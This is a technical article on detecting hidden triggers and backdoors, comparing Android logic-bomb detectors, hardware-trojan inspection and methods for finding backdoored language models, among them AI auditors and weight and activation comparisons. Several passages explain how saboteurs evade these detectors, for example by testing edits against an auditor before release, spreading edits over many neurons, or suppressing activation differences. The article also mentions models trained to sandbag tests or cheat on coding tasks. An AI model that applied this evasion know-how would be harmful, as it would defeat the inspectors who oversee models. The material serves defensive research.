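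Two of the other features are more interesting. One records whether the guarded code uses the value that the condition tested. An app that checks whether it has a location will normally go on to use the location, whereas a logic bomb that checks the date and then copies the contacts has no further need for the date. The other compares what happens when the condition holds with what happens when it doesn't. If *A* and *B* are the sets of sensitive operations on the two branches, the difference is

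$$J = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

This score is 0 when both branches use the same sensitive operations and 1 when they have none in common. A logic bomb should score high, because one branch does harm while the other runs normally.

Samhi and colleagues trained Difuzer's detector on 10,000 conditions from apps that no antivirus program had flagged. Training draws a boundary around nearly all of these conditions, and Difuzer reports any new condition that falls outside it. This method doesn't require examples of logic bombs, which helps because hardly any public collections of them exist.

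The researchers ran Difuzer on 10,000 malicious apps from 2020. With library code excluded, the first stage found an average of 14.6 candidate conditions per app, and the search for abnormal conditions cut this to 0.24. The whole analysis took about 34 seconds per app. Difuzer flagged 259 apps, and the researchers checked 102 of them by hand.

They reported a precision of 99.02%, which is the share of flagged apps that contained what they call a suspicious hidden sensitive operation. This is a sensitive action behind a condition that seems out of place in the app. Only 30 of the 102 flagged apps contained a logic bomb (29.7% of the correct detections), so about seven in ten alarms were false for an inspector looking for logic bombs.

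Difuzer also flagged 3.54% of a sample of benign apps. It flagged 3.39% of the malicious apps with library code included and 2.59% without, so an alarm is practically no evidence of whether an app is malicious. Difuzer can still work well for what Samhi and colleagues designed it to do, which is to show analysts where in an app to look first. While checking alarms in the benign sample, they found an app that existed mainly to bombard its users with advertisements. This led them to eight such apps, which Google removed from its store, although the condition that first caught their attention did not trigger the advertisements.

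Nobody knows how many logic bombs Difuzer misses, because nobody has a complete list of those in the sample. A comparison with the rebuilt TriggerScope gives some idea. The researchers took 102 malicious apps that TriggerScope had flagged and checked by hand what each tool had found in them. TriggerScope had found five logic bombs and Difuzer seven, two of them the same. The apps therefore contained at least ten, of which Difuzer missed at least three and TriggerScope at least five.

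Both tools also depend on the saboteur writing a condition that looks odd. *Beyond Conventional Triggers* (2026) criticises recent detectors in general for mostly assuming that a trigger is explicit or easy to distinguish from an app's normal logic.

### Idle logic in circuits

Chip designers, who often have no trusted copy either, have worked on the same problem since at least 2010. Three well-known detectors are all based on the observation that a trojan has to stay quiet during testing, so an inspector can look for parts of the circuit that do nothing, or nearly nothing.

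A small circuit shows how each one works. Suppose that a chip opens a protected area of memory when the output *f* is 1. The input *d*<sub>2</sub> is 1 when a program asks for access, and *d*<sub>1</sub> is 1 when the program has permission. An honest circuit computes *f* = *d*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub>, where writing two signals side by side means "and". A saboteur has added two trigger inputs, *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub>, so that the circuit computes

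$$f = d_2\,(d_1 + t_1 t_2)$$

where the plus sign means "or". Now a program without permission also gets access if both trigger inputs are 1. Zhang, Yuan and Xu, in *DeTrust*, use this formula to compare the three detectors, though the story about memory is only an illustration.

Matthew Hicks and colleagues published the earliest of the three, Unused Circuit Identification (UCI), in 2010. According to *Defeating UCI*, by Sturton, Hicks and colleagues, UCI first lists every pair of signals in which the second depends on the first, then simulates the design's test suite and notes which pairs ever differ. If two signals were equal throughout, a plain wire could replace all the logic between them without changing the result of any test, so UCI flags that logic. In the example, if no test sets both trigger inputs to 1, *f* equals the honest result *d*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> in every test,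 and UCI flags the logic between them.

VeriTrust, from 2013, looks for unnecessary inputs instead. It records which input combinations the tests have exercised and treats the output for every other combination as free to be either 0 or 1. Then it checks whether this makes any input redundant. In the example, the tests never cover the four combinations in which both trigger inputs, *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub>, are 1. Setting those four outputs to match *d*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> makes both trigger inputs redundant, so VeriTrust flags them.

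UCI and VeriTrust can help find a trojan that a test suite fails to trigger, because they flag logic that the tests did not exercise. They also flag legitimate logic that the tests happened to miss, so running more tests shortens the list of suspects.

FANCI, which Waksman and two colleagues also published in 2013, needs no tests at all. It calculates how much influence each input has on a signal. The *control value* of an input is

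$$CV = \frac{\text{input combinations in which flipping it changes the output}}{\text{all input combinations}}$$

The example has four inputs and therefore 16 combinations.

| Input | Flipping it changes *f* when | Combinations | Control value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t*<sub>1</sub> | *t*<sub>2</sub> = 1, *d*<sub>1</sub> = 0 and *d*<sub>2</sub> = 1 | 2 of 16 | 0.125 |
| *t*<sub>2</sub> | *t*<sub>1</sub> = 1, *d*<sub>1</sub> = 0 and *d*<sub>2</sub> = 1 | 2 of 16 | 0.125 |
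| *d*<sub>1</sub> | *d*<sub>2</sub> = 1, and *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub> are not both 1 | 6 of 16 | 0.375 |
| *d*<sub>2</sub> | *d*<sub>1</sub> = 1, or *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub> are both 1 | 10 of 16 | 0.625 |

The two trigger inputs have the least influence. FANCI combines the control values for each signal, for instance by averaging them, and flags the signal if the result is below a threshold. Here the average is 0.3125, which isn't very low because a two-bit trigger isn't very rare. With a 64-bit trigger, each trigger input matters only when the other 63 all have the right value, so its control value is at most 1 in 2<sup>63</sup>. Such a trigger is hopeless to find by random testing, but its rarity makes it easier for FANCI to detect. For large blocks of logic, FANCI estimates the control values from a sample of input combinations.

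VeriTrust and FANCI both caught every trojan in Trust-Hub, a public benchmark collection. This is less impressive than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues mention that a much cruder method, listing the parts of the design that the tests never reached, also catches many of them.

### Trojans designed to pass

Researchers, including some of the detectors' own developers, then set out to design trojans that the detectors would miss. Sturton and colleagues, including Hicks, systematically searched very small circuits and found some with hidden behaviour that UCI doesn't flag, even if the tests cover every input that doesn't meet the trigger condition. They showed that one of these circuits could compromise a complete processor. UCI misses them because it uses the test suite as the definition of correct behaviour, so it doesn't flag any logic that has a visible effect during the tests.

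Zhang, Yuan and Xu, who had helped to develop VeriTrust, redesigned ten known trojans, seven of them from Trust-Hub, to evade it. After all twelve of their test programs had run, neither VeriTrust nor UCI had flagged any of the ten. With fewer than four programs, both tools flagged some of the trojans, but they also listed so many suspects that an inspector would have struggled to check them all. VeriTrust relied on the assumption that trigger inputs are redundant to a circuit's normal work, and it checked this only within one block of logic at a time, meaning the logic between one set of storage elements and the next.

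FANCI also analyses each block separately, so it missed the redesigned trojans, in which no single block gave the trigger away. FANCI's developers had suggested flagging signals that scored below 0.001, but the trojans' signals scored about 0.1. When Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold just enough to catch the trojan in each of five test circuits, FANCI also flagged between 31% and 44% of the legitimate signals. The largest circuit was a processor of about 143,000 gates, and an engineer would have had to look through nearly half of it to find the 184 gates that made up the trojan.

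Analysing several blocks together would expose the redesigned trojans, but the inspector doesn't know how many blocks a trigger might span, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of blocks. Ordinary inputs also influence a distant output less than a nearby one, so their control values fall too and false alarms increase. At the extreme, the inspector would have to check every possible state of the chip. Zhang and colleagues suggest limiting the full analysis to the most important parts, such as the circuits that handle encryption keys, though they add that there is no settled way to choose them.

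Because FANCI needs no tests, an inspector can use it without trusting the people who wrote the test suite, but a saboteur can also run it on a trojan beforehand and keep adjusting the design until the trojan passes. With UCI and VeriTrust, the saboteur has to guess which tests the inspector will use.

The detectors still have some value. They may well catch a saboteur who has never heard of them, and a saboteur who knows about them must do more work. But the Trust-Hub trojans were designed before the detectors existed, so a perfect score on them was a poor guide to how well the detectors would find trojans designed afterwards.

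### Why a network has no visible condition

The weights of a language model give an inspector far less to read than a program or a circuit does. The model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, *h*, and passes it through a series of layers. Part of each layer consists of thousands of neurons. In many current models, neuron *n* has three lists of weights, *g<sub>n</sub>*, *u<sub>n</sub>* and *d<sub>n</sub>*, and first computes how active it is:

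$$a_n(h) = \text{silu}(g_n \cdot h)\,(u_n \cdot h)$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. The function silu is close to zero for large negative numbers and leaves large positive ones nearly unchanged. The neuron then adds *a<sub>n</sub>*(*h*) times *d<sub>n</sub>* to the layer's output. The weights *g<sub>n</sub>* therefore act as a gate that determines when the neuron is active, and *d<sub>n</sub>* determines what it contributes.

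This gate is the closest thing in the model to an if-statement, but the resemblance is loose. Anyone can read a line of code that compares the date with 31 July. The gate opens by degrees when thousands of unlabelled numbers lie in roughly a certain direction, which may not correspond to anything people have a word for. The condition can also be spread across many gates in many layers.

The methods for circuits don't transfer directly either. A control value makes sense because flipping a wire often leaves the output unchanged. In a network, changing one number in *h* changes almost every later number at least slightly, so an inspector would have to decide how large a change counts as influence, and on which inputs to measure it.

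UCI flags logic that a plain wire could replace without affecting any test. A fairly good counterpart in AI models is the *dormant neuron*, which the inspector could delete with hardly any effect on the model's predictions for ordinary text. A saboteur could therefore give it new weights without spoiling the model's everyday performance.

However, an engineer generally puts a gate into a chip for a reason, so an idle one needs explaining. Nobody chooses each neuron in a trained model for a purpose, and even models that nobody has tampered with contain many neurons that are inactive on most inputs. Some may be useful for a language or subject missing from the inspector's sample of text. A list of dormant neurons therefore shows where a saboteur could have hidden a trigger, but not whether anyone did. Some defenders prefer to prune such neurons without first deciding whether they are malicious.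 An inspector who wants to determine that needs further evidence that someone has altered one.

### The Lazarus detection experiment

A team at Microsoft looked for such signs in November 2026. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, studied a backdoor called Lazarus, in which a saboteur edits a few dormant neurons in a model's last layer so that a trigger makes the model issue a fixed command. Two of the team, Severi and Bullwinkel, had also worked on the scanner that gets a poisoned model to leak its trigger.

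The detection experiment used 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean ones. The clean ones were public models, including the three from which the edited versions were made. The detectors had no original weights for comparison.

They first used two leading AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as auditors. The auditor started afresh on each checkpoint and had up to two hours. It could examine the weights and run the model, but it had no internet access and no hints about the trigger, the payload or the location of any edit. At the end it had to call the checkpoint tampered, clean or undetermined. The table shows how many checkpoints received each verdict, with the few failed audits counted as undetermined.

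| Auditor | Checkpoints | Tampered | Clean | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Both auditors made very few false accusations, so a verdict of "tampered" was good evidence in this experiment. Their other verdicts are harder to use. GPT-6 Astra never called anything clean, which is defensible given the impossibility results in the previous section, but the owner of an untampered model gets no verdict confirming that. Claude Opus 5.5 did call checkpoints clean, including 47 of the 114 edited ones (41%).

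It is still impressive that a general-purpose model, given two hours and no clues, found edits to a few neurons among many thousands in more than half of the cases. In an earlier trial, one session of Claude Opus 5 examined an edited checkpoint, found all seven altered neurons and worked out a recognisable piece of the payload. But its instructions contained an example that happened to name one of the seven, so this wasn't a blind test. A second session, on the clean version of the same model, mistook a normal quirk of language models for tampering.

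Zeng and colleagues then turned the auditors' approach into a set of fixed measurements. The main one uses the overall size, or norm, of a neuron's three lists of weights. For each neuron in the last layer it adds up the logarithms of the three norms, and then measures how far the total lies from what is typical for the layer:

$$\text{score} = \max_n \left| z\big(\log\lVert g_n\rVert + \log\lVert u_n\rVert + \log\lVert d_n\rVert\big) \right|$$

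Here *z* is each total's distance from the layer's median, and the checkpoint's score is that of its most unusual neuron. A second measurement uses ranks to check whether the same neuron is near the top or bottom of the layer on all three norms.

The researchers based three more measurements on their knowledge of how Lazarus works. They take the neuron with the largest output weights and check how large those weights are, whether they point towards a particular token, and whether the neuron's other two lists are suspiciously alike. A simple statistical model combines the measurements into a probability that somebody has edited the checkpoint. The researchers fitted the model on 151 checkpoints and tested it on the other 66, of which 35 were edited and 31 were clean.

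| Measurements used | Edited checkpoints caught | False alarms on clean checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| The two suggested by AI audits | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 10 of 31 (32.3%) |
| The three based on how Lazarus works | 28 of 35 (80.0%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) |
| All five | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) |

The main result is 91.4% detection with 9.7% false alarms, but with only 31 clean checkpoints, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. In the table, the two general measurements alone caught just as many edits but flagged nearly a third of the clean models. False alarms fell only when the team added measurements designed around this particular backdoor, which an inspector facing an unknown kind of edit would not have.

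A more serious limitation is that the 114 edited checkpoints come from only six cases: three original models, each combined with two kinds of trigger. Zeng and colleagues produced 19 versions of each case, mostly by varying the settings of the editing procedure, and then divided the checkpoints at random between fitting and testing. Nearly every edited checkpoint in the test must therefore have had close variants among those used to fit the detector. The result shows that the detector can recognise further versions of the same few edits. Zeng and colleagues say that they tested it on one family of edits and that trials on other families are still needed.

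### Whether the circuit lesson carries over

Detection of edited weights is now roughly where circuit inspection was in 2013, with detectors that do well on the examples available when they were built. The next stage will probably be similar to what followed for circuits. The Lazarus measurements also share one of FANCI's limitations, which is that they search only part of the design. They examine only the last layer, so they would not cover an edit anywhere else in the model.

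They also depend on the edit being concentrated in a few neurons. Zeng and colleagues prove a guarantee for the case in which the saboteur uses one neuron for each token of the payload. Under certain conditions, every edited neuron must then have a product of norms above a known minimum, so an inspector who sets the threshold low enough will catch them all. When the edit uses *N* neurons, the theorem guarantees only that the largest product satisfies

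$$\max_n \lVert g_n\rVert\,\lVert u_n\rVert\,\lVert d_n\rVert \;\ge\; \frac{C}{N}$$

where *C* depends on the strength of the combined effect and on the inputs. As *N* grows, the minimum shrinks towards the values found in ordinary neurons. The researchers point out that a weaker guarantee doesn't prove that detection would get worse in practice. The theorem also concerns a simple threshold on the product, which is not quite what their detector uses. Still, the guarantee disappears in just the situation that inspectors should worry about.

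Concentrated edits are probably not the usual case. When a backdoor comes from poisoned training data, the ordinary training process creates it by changing weights broadly, which may leave no neuron with unusual weights. The same is true of conditional behaviour that nobody planted. The Lazarus experiment included neither case, and there is no reason to expect its measurements to detect them. For poisoned models, the scanner that looks for leaked training examples is the better tool, though it misses some cases too.

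A saboteur who controls the hardware has another way to evade weight inspection. In *HAMLOCK*, the model answers correctly even when the trigger is present and misbehaves only on the altered chip, so an inspector with only the model file will find no complete backdoor in it.

AI auditors may hold up better against saboteurs than fixed measurements do. FANCI makes the same calculation every time, so a saboteur knows what to avoid. An AI auditor is harder to plan for because it can form its own hypotheses, run the model and follow up odd results, and it should improve as models do. But anyone can use the same auditor, so a saboteur could run it on many versions of an edited model and release only one that passed. Nobody seems to have tested how well auditors do under those conditions, so for now the 73% and 56% detection rates apply only to saboteurs who didn't check their models against the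 auditor first.

An inspector also has to work out what an alarm means. When TSOpen flags a real logic bomb, a person can open the code and see within minutes what it does. An alarm about a neuron in the last layer can be nearly as useful, because that neuron's output feeds almost directly into the choice of the next token. Deeper in the model, as Matsuoka warned, suspicious weights are much harder to interpret. An inspector may find a strange-looking neuron, hear from the owner that training made it that way, and have no way to check. If the original weights are available, the inspector can at least compare against them to see whether anyone has changed that neuron since.

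## Comparing the suspect with a trusted copy

With a trusted copy, inspectors can look for differences instead of searching for hidden logic directly, and someone should be able to explain each difference. Even a trigger that rarely fires shows up as extra circuitry in a chip or a changed weight in a model.

Comparing a chip with a trusted copy is difficult. The surest way to establish that a chip is clean is to take it apart, which destroys it, and even two clean chips from the same factory differ slightly. A model file can be copied exactly for almost no money. But people often alter models for legitimate reasons, so the inspector has to distinguish those changes from a saboteur's.

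### Fingerprinting chips by their power use

Small variations in temperature, pressure and materials during manufacture make some transistors faster than others, so power use varies from chip to chip. An inspector who simply compared two chips would always find a difference.

Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007) proposed a way to check a whole batch while destroying only a few chips. The inspector runs those few on fixed inputs and records their power use, then takes them apart to confirm that they are genuine. The recordings become a fingerprint for the batch, and a statistical test compares every other chip with it. The inspector can also measure temperature or electromagnetic emissions instead of power.

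The power that a suspect chip draws at time *t* is roughly a sum of four parts:

$$r(t) = p(t) + v(t) + m(t) + \tau(t)$$

Here *p* is what the design should draw, *v* is this chip's manufacturing variation, *m* is measurement noise and *τ* is the contribution of a trojan, if there is one. Averaging over the known-good chips gives an estimate of *p*, and repeating each measurement makes *m* small. That leaves *v*, which can easily be larger than *τ*. The Karhunen–Loève expansion breaks the variation among the good chips into separate patterns and ranks them by strength. Good chips hardly differ in the weakest patterns, so a small contribution from a trojan can stand out there even if the trojan doesn't fire.

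In power simulations, Agrawal and colleagues detected trojans three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the main circuit. According to Jin and Makris in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint*, the main circuit performed RSA encryption and the trojans ranged from 1.4% down to 0.01% of its size.

That is impressive for a modest-sized circuit, but in a chip with 100 million transistors, a ten-thousandth is 10,000 transistors, and a comparator for a 64-bit trigger needs only about a thousand. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledged that finding smaller trojans in chips of that size would require engineers to design the chips differently. Manufacturing variation also limits the method, and *Quantification of Power Based Hardware Trojan Detection* calls it the method's "main enemy". According to Jin and Makris, power fingerprinting works when the trojan is fairly large and the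 variation fairly low, but variation in modern processes can reach ±7.5%.

Jin and Makris proposed measuring delays instead. Total power combines the activity of the whole chip, whereas a signal's travel time depends only on the gates along its path, so a tiny trojan can make a large difference to one path's delay. They simulated 990 genuine copies of a small encryption circuit with variation of ±7.5% and measured 10,432 delays on each. They sorted the delays into 64 groups and reduced each group to three numbers, which let them plot each chip as a point in three dimensions. For each group, they drew the tightest convex surface around the genuine chips. A chip that lay far outside at least one of these surfaces was suspect.

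The method caught every simulated chip with a two-bit comparator inserted into a signal path, though the comparator took up just 0.13% of the circuit. It was less reliable for a counter that read a signal without altering it, even though the counter was almost six times as large. Jin and Makris also needed more reference chips than Agrawal and colleagues did, and a real inspector would have to reverse-engineer each of them. *LASCA*, by Vakil, Behnia and colleagues, describes a delay test that uses machine learning and needs no golden chip. The expected delays then normally come from the design, so the inspector has to trust the design instead.

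### Comparing photographs of a chip with its design

An inspector with the design files can also check directly whether the factory built what the designer sent. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues did this for four chips from successive manufacturing generations, nominally 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres.

Engineers assemble most digital chips from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logical operation. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, researchers couldn't alter finished chips, so they altered the design files instead, which produces the same kind of mismatch between chip and design. For each chip, one team made ten changes at random positions in the design, adding four cells and replacing six. A second team had to find the changes without knowing what they were or where they had been made.

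The second team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and lined up thousands of images with the design. To find added cells, its software looked for vias, the vertical connections that show up as bright dots, in places where the design had only filler. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with a reference image of another cell with the same label, because a replaced cell would look different from others of its supposed type.

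| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms, added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms, replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Hours of computing | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

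The team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. About one flag in fifteen was a real change, but a person can look through all 554 small pictures in a day. FANCI, which works without a reference, left far more to check when Zhang and colleagues tuned it to catch their redesigned trojans.

All three misses were on the 28 nm chip. Puschner and colleagues hoped that sharper images and better software would fix this. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, went back to the same photographs to find out whether the images or the cells themselves were to blame. They averaged many pictures of each type of cell to remove noise, then compared every pair of types that had the same width but different functions:

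$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{vias that match}}{\text{all vias in both cells}}$$

A score of 0 means that the two patterns are identical. The average was between 0.63 and 0.65 for the three older generations and 0.50 for the 28 nm one. Five pairs of 28 nm cells scored 0, as did one pair each at 90 and 40 nm. In most of these pairs, one cell computes the opposite of the other. A better microscope of the same kind could therefore help tell similar cells apart, but not these identical pairs.

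Dorschel and colleagues used via positions to find all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first study had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 at 28 nm, but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nm, where the software mistook bright specks for vias. The perfect detection rate also depends on the first team having chosen its replacements at random. The method relies on cells with different functions looking different, so a saboteur who knows which of them look alike can use those cells. Dorschel and colleagues designed such a backdoor for a processor but did not manufacture it, and concluded that this kind of imaging would not reveal it.

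Their remedy is for the designer to avoid the nine types of cell in the five identical 28 nm pairs. Every remaining cell then looks different from anything a saboteur could put in its place. In their test design, this increased area by only 0.013% and power by 0.022%.

Imaging destroys the chip, so the inspector examines a sample and has to assume the rest of the batch is the same. Both studies also assume the design is clean, so a chip that faithfully copies a sabotaged design would pass.

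### Comparing a model's weights with its declared base

Model files have no manufacturing variation. If a downloaded file is supposed to be an unmodified release, the inspector can compare it bit by bit with the developer's copy, and any difference needs explaining.

The harder case is a model that someone has openly modified, usually by fine-tuning or compressing a published base model. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing such a model with its declared base, because fine-tuning and compression change weights broadly, whereas the kind of backdoor they studied changes a few lists of weights by a lot. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Microsoft advises making this comparison before deployment and after every update. One of the researchers, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, said that reliable detection requires the original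 weights. His position is stronger than the results of their reference-free detector might suggest.

The contrast comes from how training works. At each step, the training algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error on a batch of examples. Almost every weight has some effect, so almost every weight moves. But the usual algorithms limit each move to roughly a preset amount, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.00001, a thousand steps can shift a weight by about 0.01 at most, and they usually shift it much less because successive moves partly cancel. Rounding the weights to compress a model also changes nearly all of them, each by no more than the rounding error.

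A saboteur who wants seven neurons to override a model's normal output has to change those seven drastically. For each neuron *n*, the inspector can calculate the relative change

$$c_n = \frac{\lVert w_n^{\text{suspect}} - w_n^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\lVert w_n^{\text{base}} \rVert}$$

where *w<sub>n</sub>* is the neuron's list of weights. After an ordinary fine-tune, most values of *c<sub>n</sub>* should be small and of similar size. A handful of very large ones would be a reason to look more closely, though not proof of sabotage, because people also edit a few weights directly for innocent purposes such as correcting a fact.

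Comparing weights fails when the hidden behaviour comes from ordinary training, whether through poisoned data or by accident, because the changes are then as small and widespread as those from a harmless fine-tune. A concentrated edit is also harder to see if the saboteur spreads it over more neurons, or if a large legitimate fine-tune has substantially changed the other weights. The comparison is therefore a good test for direct edits, but an outsider would probably find it easier to poison the training data, which it detects poorly.

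### Comparing outputs and activations

Another option is to give both models the same inputs and compare what they produce. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions for the next token:

$$D(x) = \sum_a p(a \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid x)}{q(a \mid x)}$$

Here *p* is the clean model's probability for token *a* and *q* is the suspect's. If the two models agree completely, *D* is 0.

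Zeng and colleagues measured an average divergence of 0.0022 between one 8-billion-parameter model and its edited version on ordinary inputs. At that divergence, the probability of any given outcome differs by at most about 3 percentage points on average. A harmless fine-tune could easily change the outputs more than this edit did. Even with a trusted copy, the inspector has to supply an input that brings out the hidden behaviour.

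Comparing activations, the numbers a model computes between input and output, can reveal more. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) tried two ways of doing this on SmolLM2-360M, a small language model. Kumar fine-tuned the model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023.

Both versions use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to represent each list of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. The first, called a crosscoder, learns from the base model's activations and the fine-tuned model's activations side by side. The second learns only from the difference between them. The test used 2,500 prompts, 500 of which contained the trigger. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, and reported the feature that best picked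 out the prompts with the trigger.

| Method, layer 18 | Active prompts that had the trigger | Triggered prompts on which the feature was active | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference, both kinds of fine-tuning | 100% | 25% | 0.40 |
| Crosscoder, small add-on matrices trained | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.01 |
| Crosscoder, all weights trained | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |

The 25% and the 0.40 look mediocre but are the highest values this test allows. Five per cent of 2,500 prompts is 125, so a feature can be active on at most 125 of the 500 triggered prompts. The combined score multiplies two terms, the harmonic mean of the first two columns and the share of clean prompts left unflagged. Its ceiling is therefore

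$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} \times (1 - 0) = 0.40$$

The difference method reached that ceiling in three of the four layers tested with one kind of fine-tuning and in all four with the other. The best crosscoder score was 0.235, in the last of these layers. A feature whose 125 strongest prompts all contain the trigger can't be due to chance, even with some 30,000 features to choose from.

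Subtracting the base first makes the hidden behaviour much easier to isolate, at least in one small model where 40% of the training examples were poisoned, but the result is still a long way from a working detector. Kumar used the trigger labels to pick the best feature, and an inspector has no such labels. The evaluation also needed prompts containing the trigger, because the feature has nothing to respond to without it. Both suspects were backdoored, so the experiment doesn't show how often a harmless fine-tune would produce an equally suspicious feature.

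### Finding the neighbourhood of a trigger

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, by Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, deals with the missing labels and the missing trigger. Like power fingerprinting, its method first accounts for ordinary variation and then examines what is left.

The inspector starts with a public model assumed to be clean, which the researchers call the anchor, and trains it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. In symbols, the training minimises

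$$\sum_x \sum_l \left\lVert h_l^{\text{anchor}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\rVert^2$$

where *h<sub>l</sub>*(*x*) stands for the activations in layer *l* on prompt *x*. The anchor picks up the harmless effects of the suspect's fine-tuning. It doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, because the ordinary prompts almost never involve the trigger. The inspector then runs both models on new prompts and ranks them by how much the activations still disagree.

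The researchers tested twelve suspect models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told that any backdoors existed, although the researchers had asked for a few topics close to the triggers. The ranking score in the table is 1 if the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first, and it is lower the further down the ranking they appear.

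| Suspects | Ranking score | Score for a random order |
|---|---|---|
| Eight backdoored models | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.17 to 0.31 |
| Gemma-2, trained to underperform on tests | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| OLMo, trained to cheat on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5, checked for political censorship | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek, checked for political censorship | 0.22 | 0.16 |

In one of the backdoored models, the trigger was a user expressing obsession with Harry Potter, and the payload was a quotation from the villain Voldemort. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above it. Neither group met the trigger condition, so the inspector could get close to the trigger without setting it off. The second result is weaker evidence because one or two of the 518 groups should score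 that high by chance, but the first is hard to attribute to chance.

This comparison could help with triggers that have no fixed wording. The model with the Department of Justice trigger scored 0.62, against 0.31 for a random order. A model with a fixed trigger string had the lowest score among the backdoored models. The researchers don't expect the method to locate an arbitrary string from general prompts, because such a string has no related topics for an inspector to find by chance. Microsoft's leak-based scanner is better suited to such strings.

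A ranking has a top ten even when the suspect is clean, so a person still has to judge whether the top prompts have anything sinister in common. The OLMo result should also carry somewhat less weight, because only one group was relevant and the model's later training had dealt almost entirely with that topic. The method may therefore have detected the training rather than the cheating.

The researchers also tried training the Harry Potter backdoor to keep its activations close to the anchor's. In the mildest of their broader attempts, the trigger worked 48% of the time instead of always, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. Haselhorst and colleagues take this as a sign that the signal is hard to suppress without damaging the backdoor. But a saboteur might accept a trigger that works half the time, and an inspector who read only the first ten groups would have missed this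 one. The altered backdoor is more likely to be discovered by accident, though, because the payload now also appeared on 8% of the inputs that should not have triggered it.

### When there is no clean original

These comparisons all need a clean model to compare with, and a model trained from scratch has no original. If the base model carries the implant, a fine-tuned version will usually inherit it, and subtracting one from the other removes the evidence. The inspector also needs custody records that give some assurance that the file described as the base is the one the developer released.

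For a model trained from scratch, the best substitute is an earlier checkpoint from the same training run. Kumar suggests comparing successive checkpoints during fine-tuning and reviewing any unusual shift in activations. This doesn't require knowing the trigger, and it works best if the implant was introduced at a definite moment, such as when an insider edited the weights or a bad batch of data entered the training set. If poisoned documents were spread through the data from the beginning, they may have affected every checkpoint to some degree.

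Saved checkpoints can also show when a hidden behaviour appeared, once somebody has found its trigger. The inspector can try the trigger on a checkpoint from halfway through training, then on one from the middle of the half in which the behaviour must have appeared, and keep halving the range. If the behaviour persists once it appears, ten tests are enough to find the first of a thousand checkpoints that has it. Outsiders can do this only if the developer shares the checkpoints.

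A comparison with a dubious base still has some value. If a fine-tuned model shows no unexplained difference from its base, the person who fine-tuned it becomes a less likely suspect, and the inspector can concentrate on the base and its developer. If training produced the conditional behaviour by accident, the base may well be free of it. Even then, a difference shows only that later training introduced something. Haselhorst and colleagues note, for example, that their comparison can't show whether anyone deliberately installed the censorship in the Chinese models.

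The reference doesn't have to be the suspect's ancestor. For several suspects, Haselhorst and colleagues used a reference from the same model family. It only has to lack the suspect's implant, so it could have different hidden triggers of its own. But separately trained models also disagree for innocent reasons, especially about which requests to refuse, and the researchers have no formal way to distinguish these disagreements from signs of tampering. A more distant relative is less likely to share the suspect's implant, but it leaves the inspector with more harmless differences to explain.

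## Comparing independently made versions

If there is no trusted system related to the suspect one, an inspector can still compare the suspect system with a version that another team made independently, and investigate any disagreement between the two.

Software engineers developed the idea in the late 1970s to deal with accidental faults. In *N-version programming*, N separate teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and compares their outputs or takes a vote. With three versions, two correct ones outvote a faulty one. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes rules that isolate the teams and require them to work differently, so that their mistakes will differ.

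### What shared hard cases do to the odds

Suppose that two versions each fail once in 1,000 runs. If the failures are independent, both versions fail together once in a million runs.

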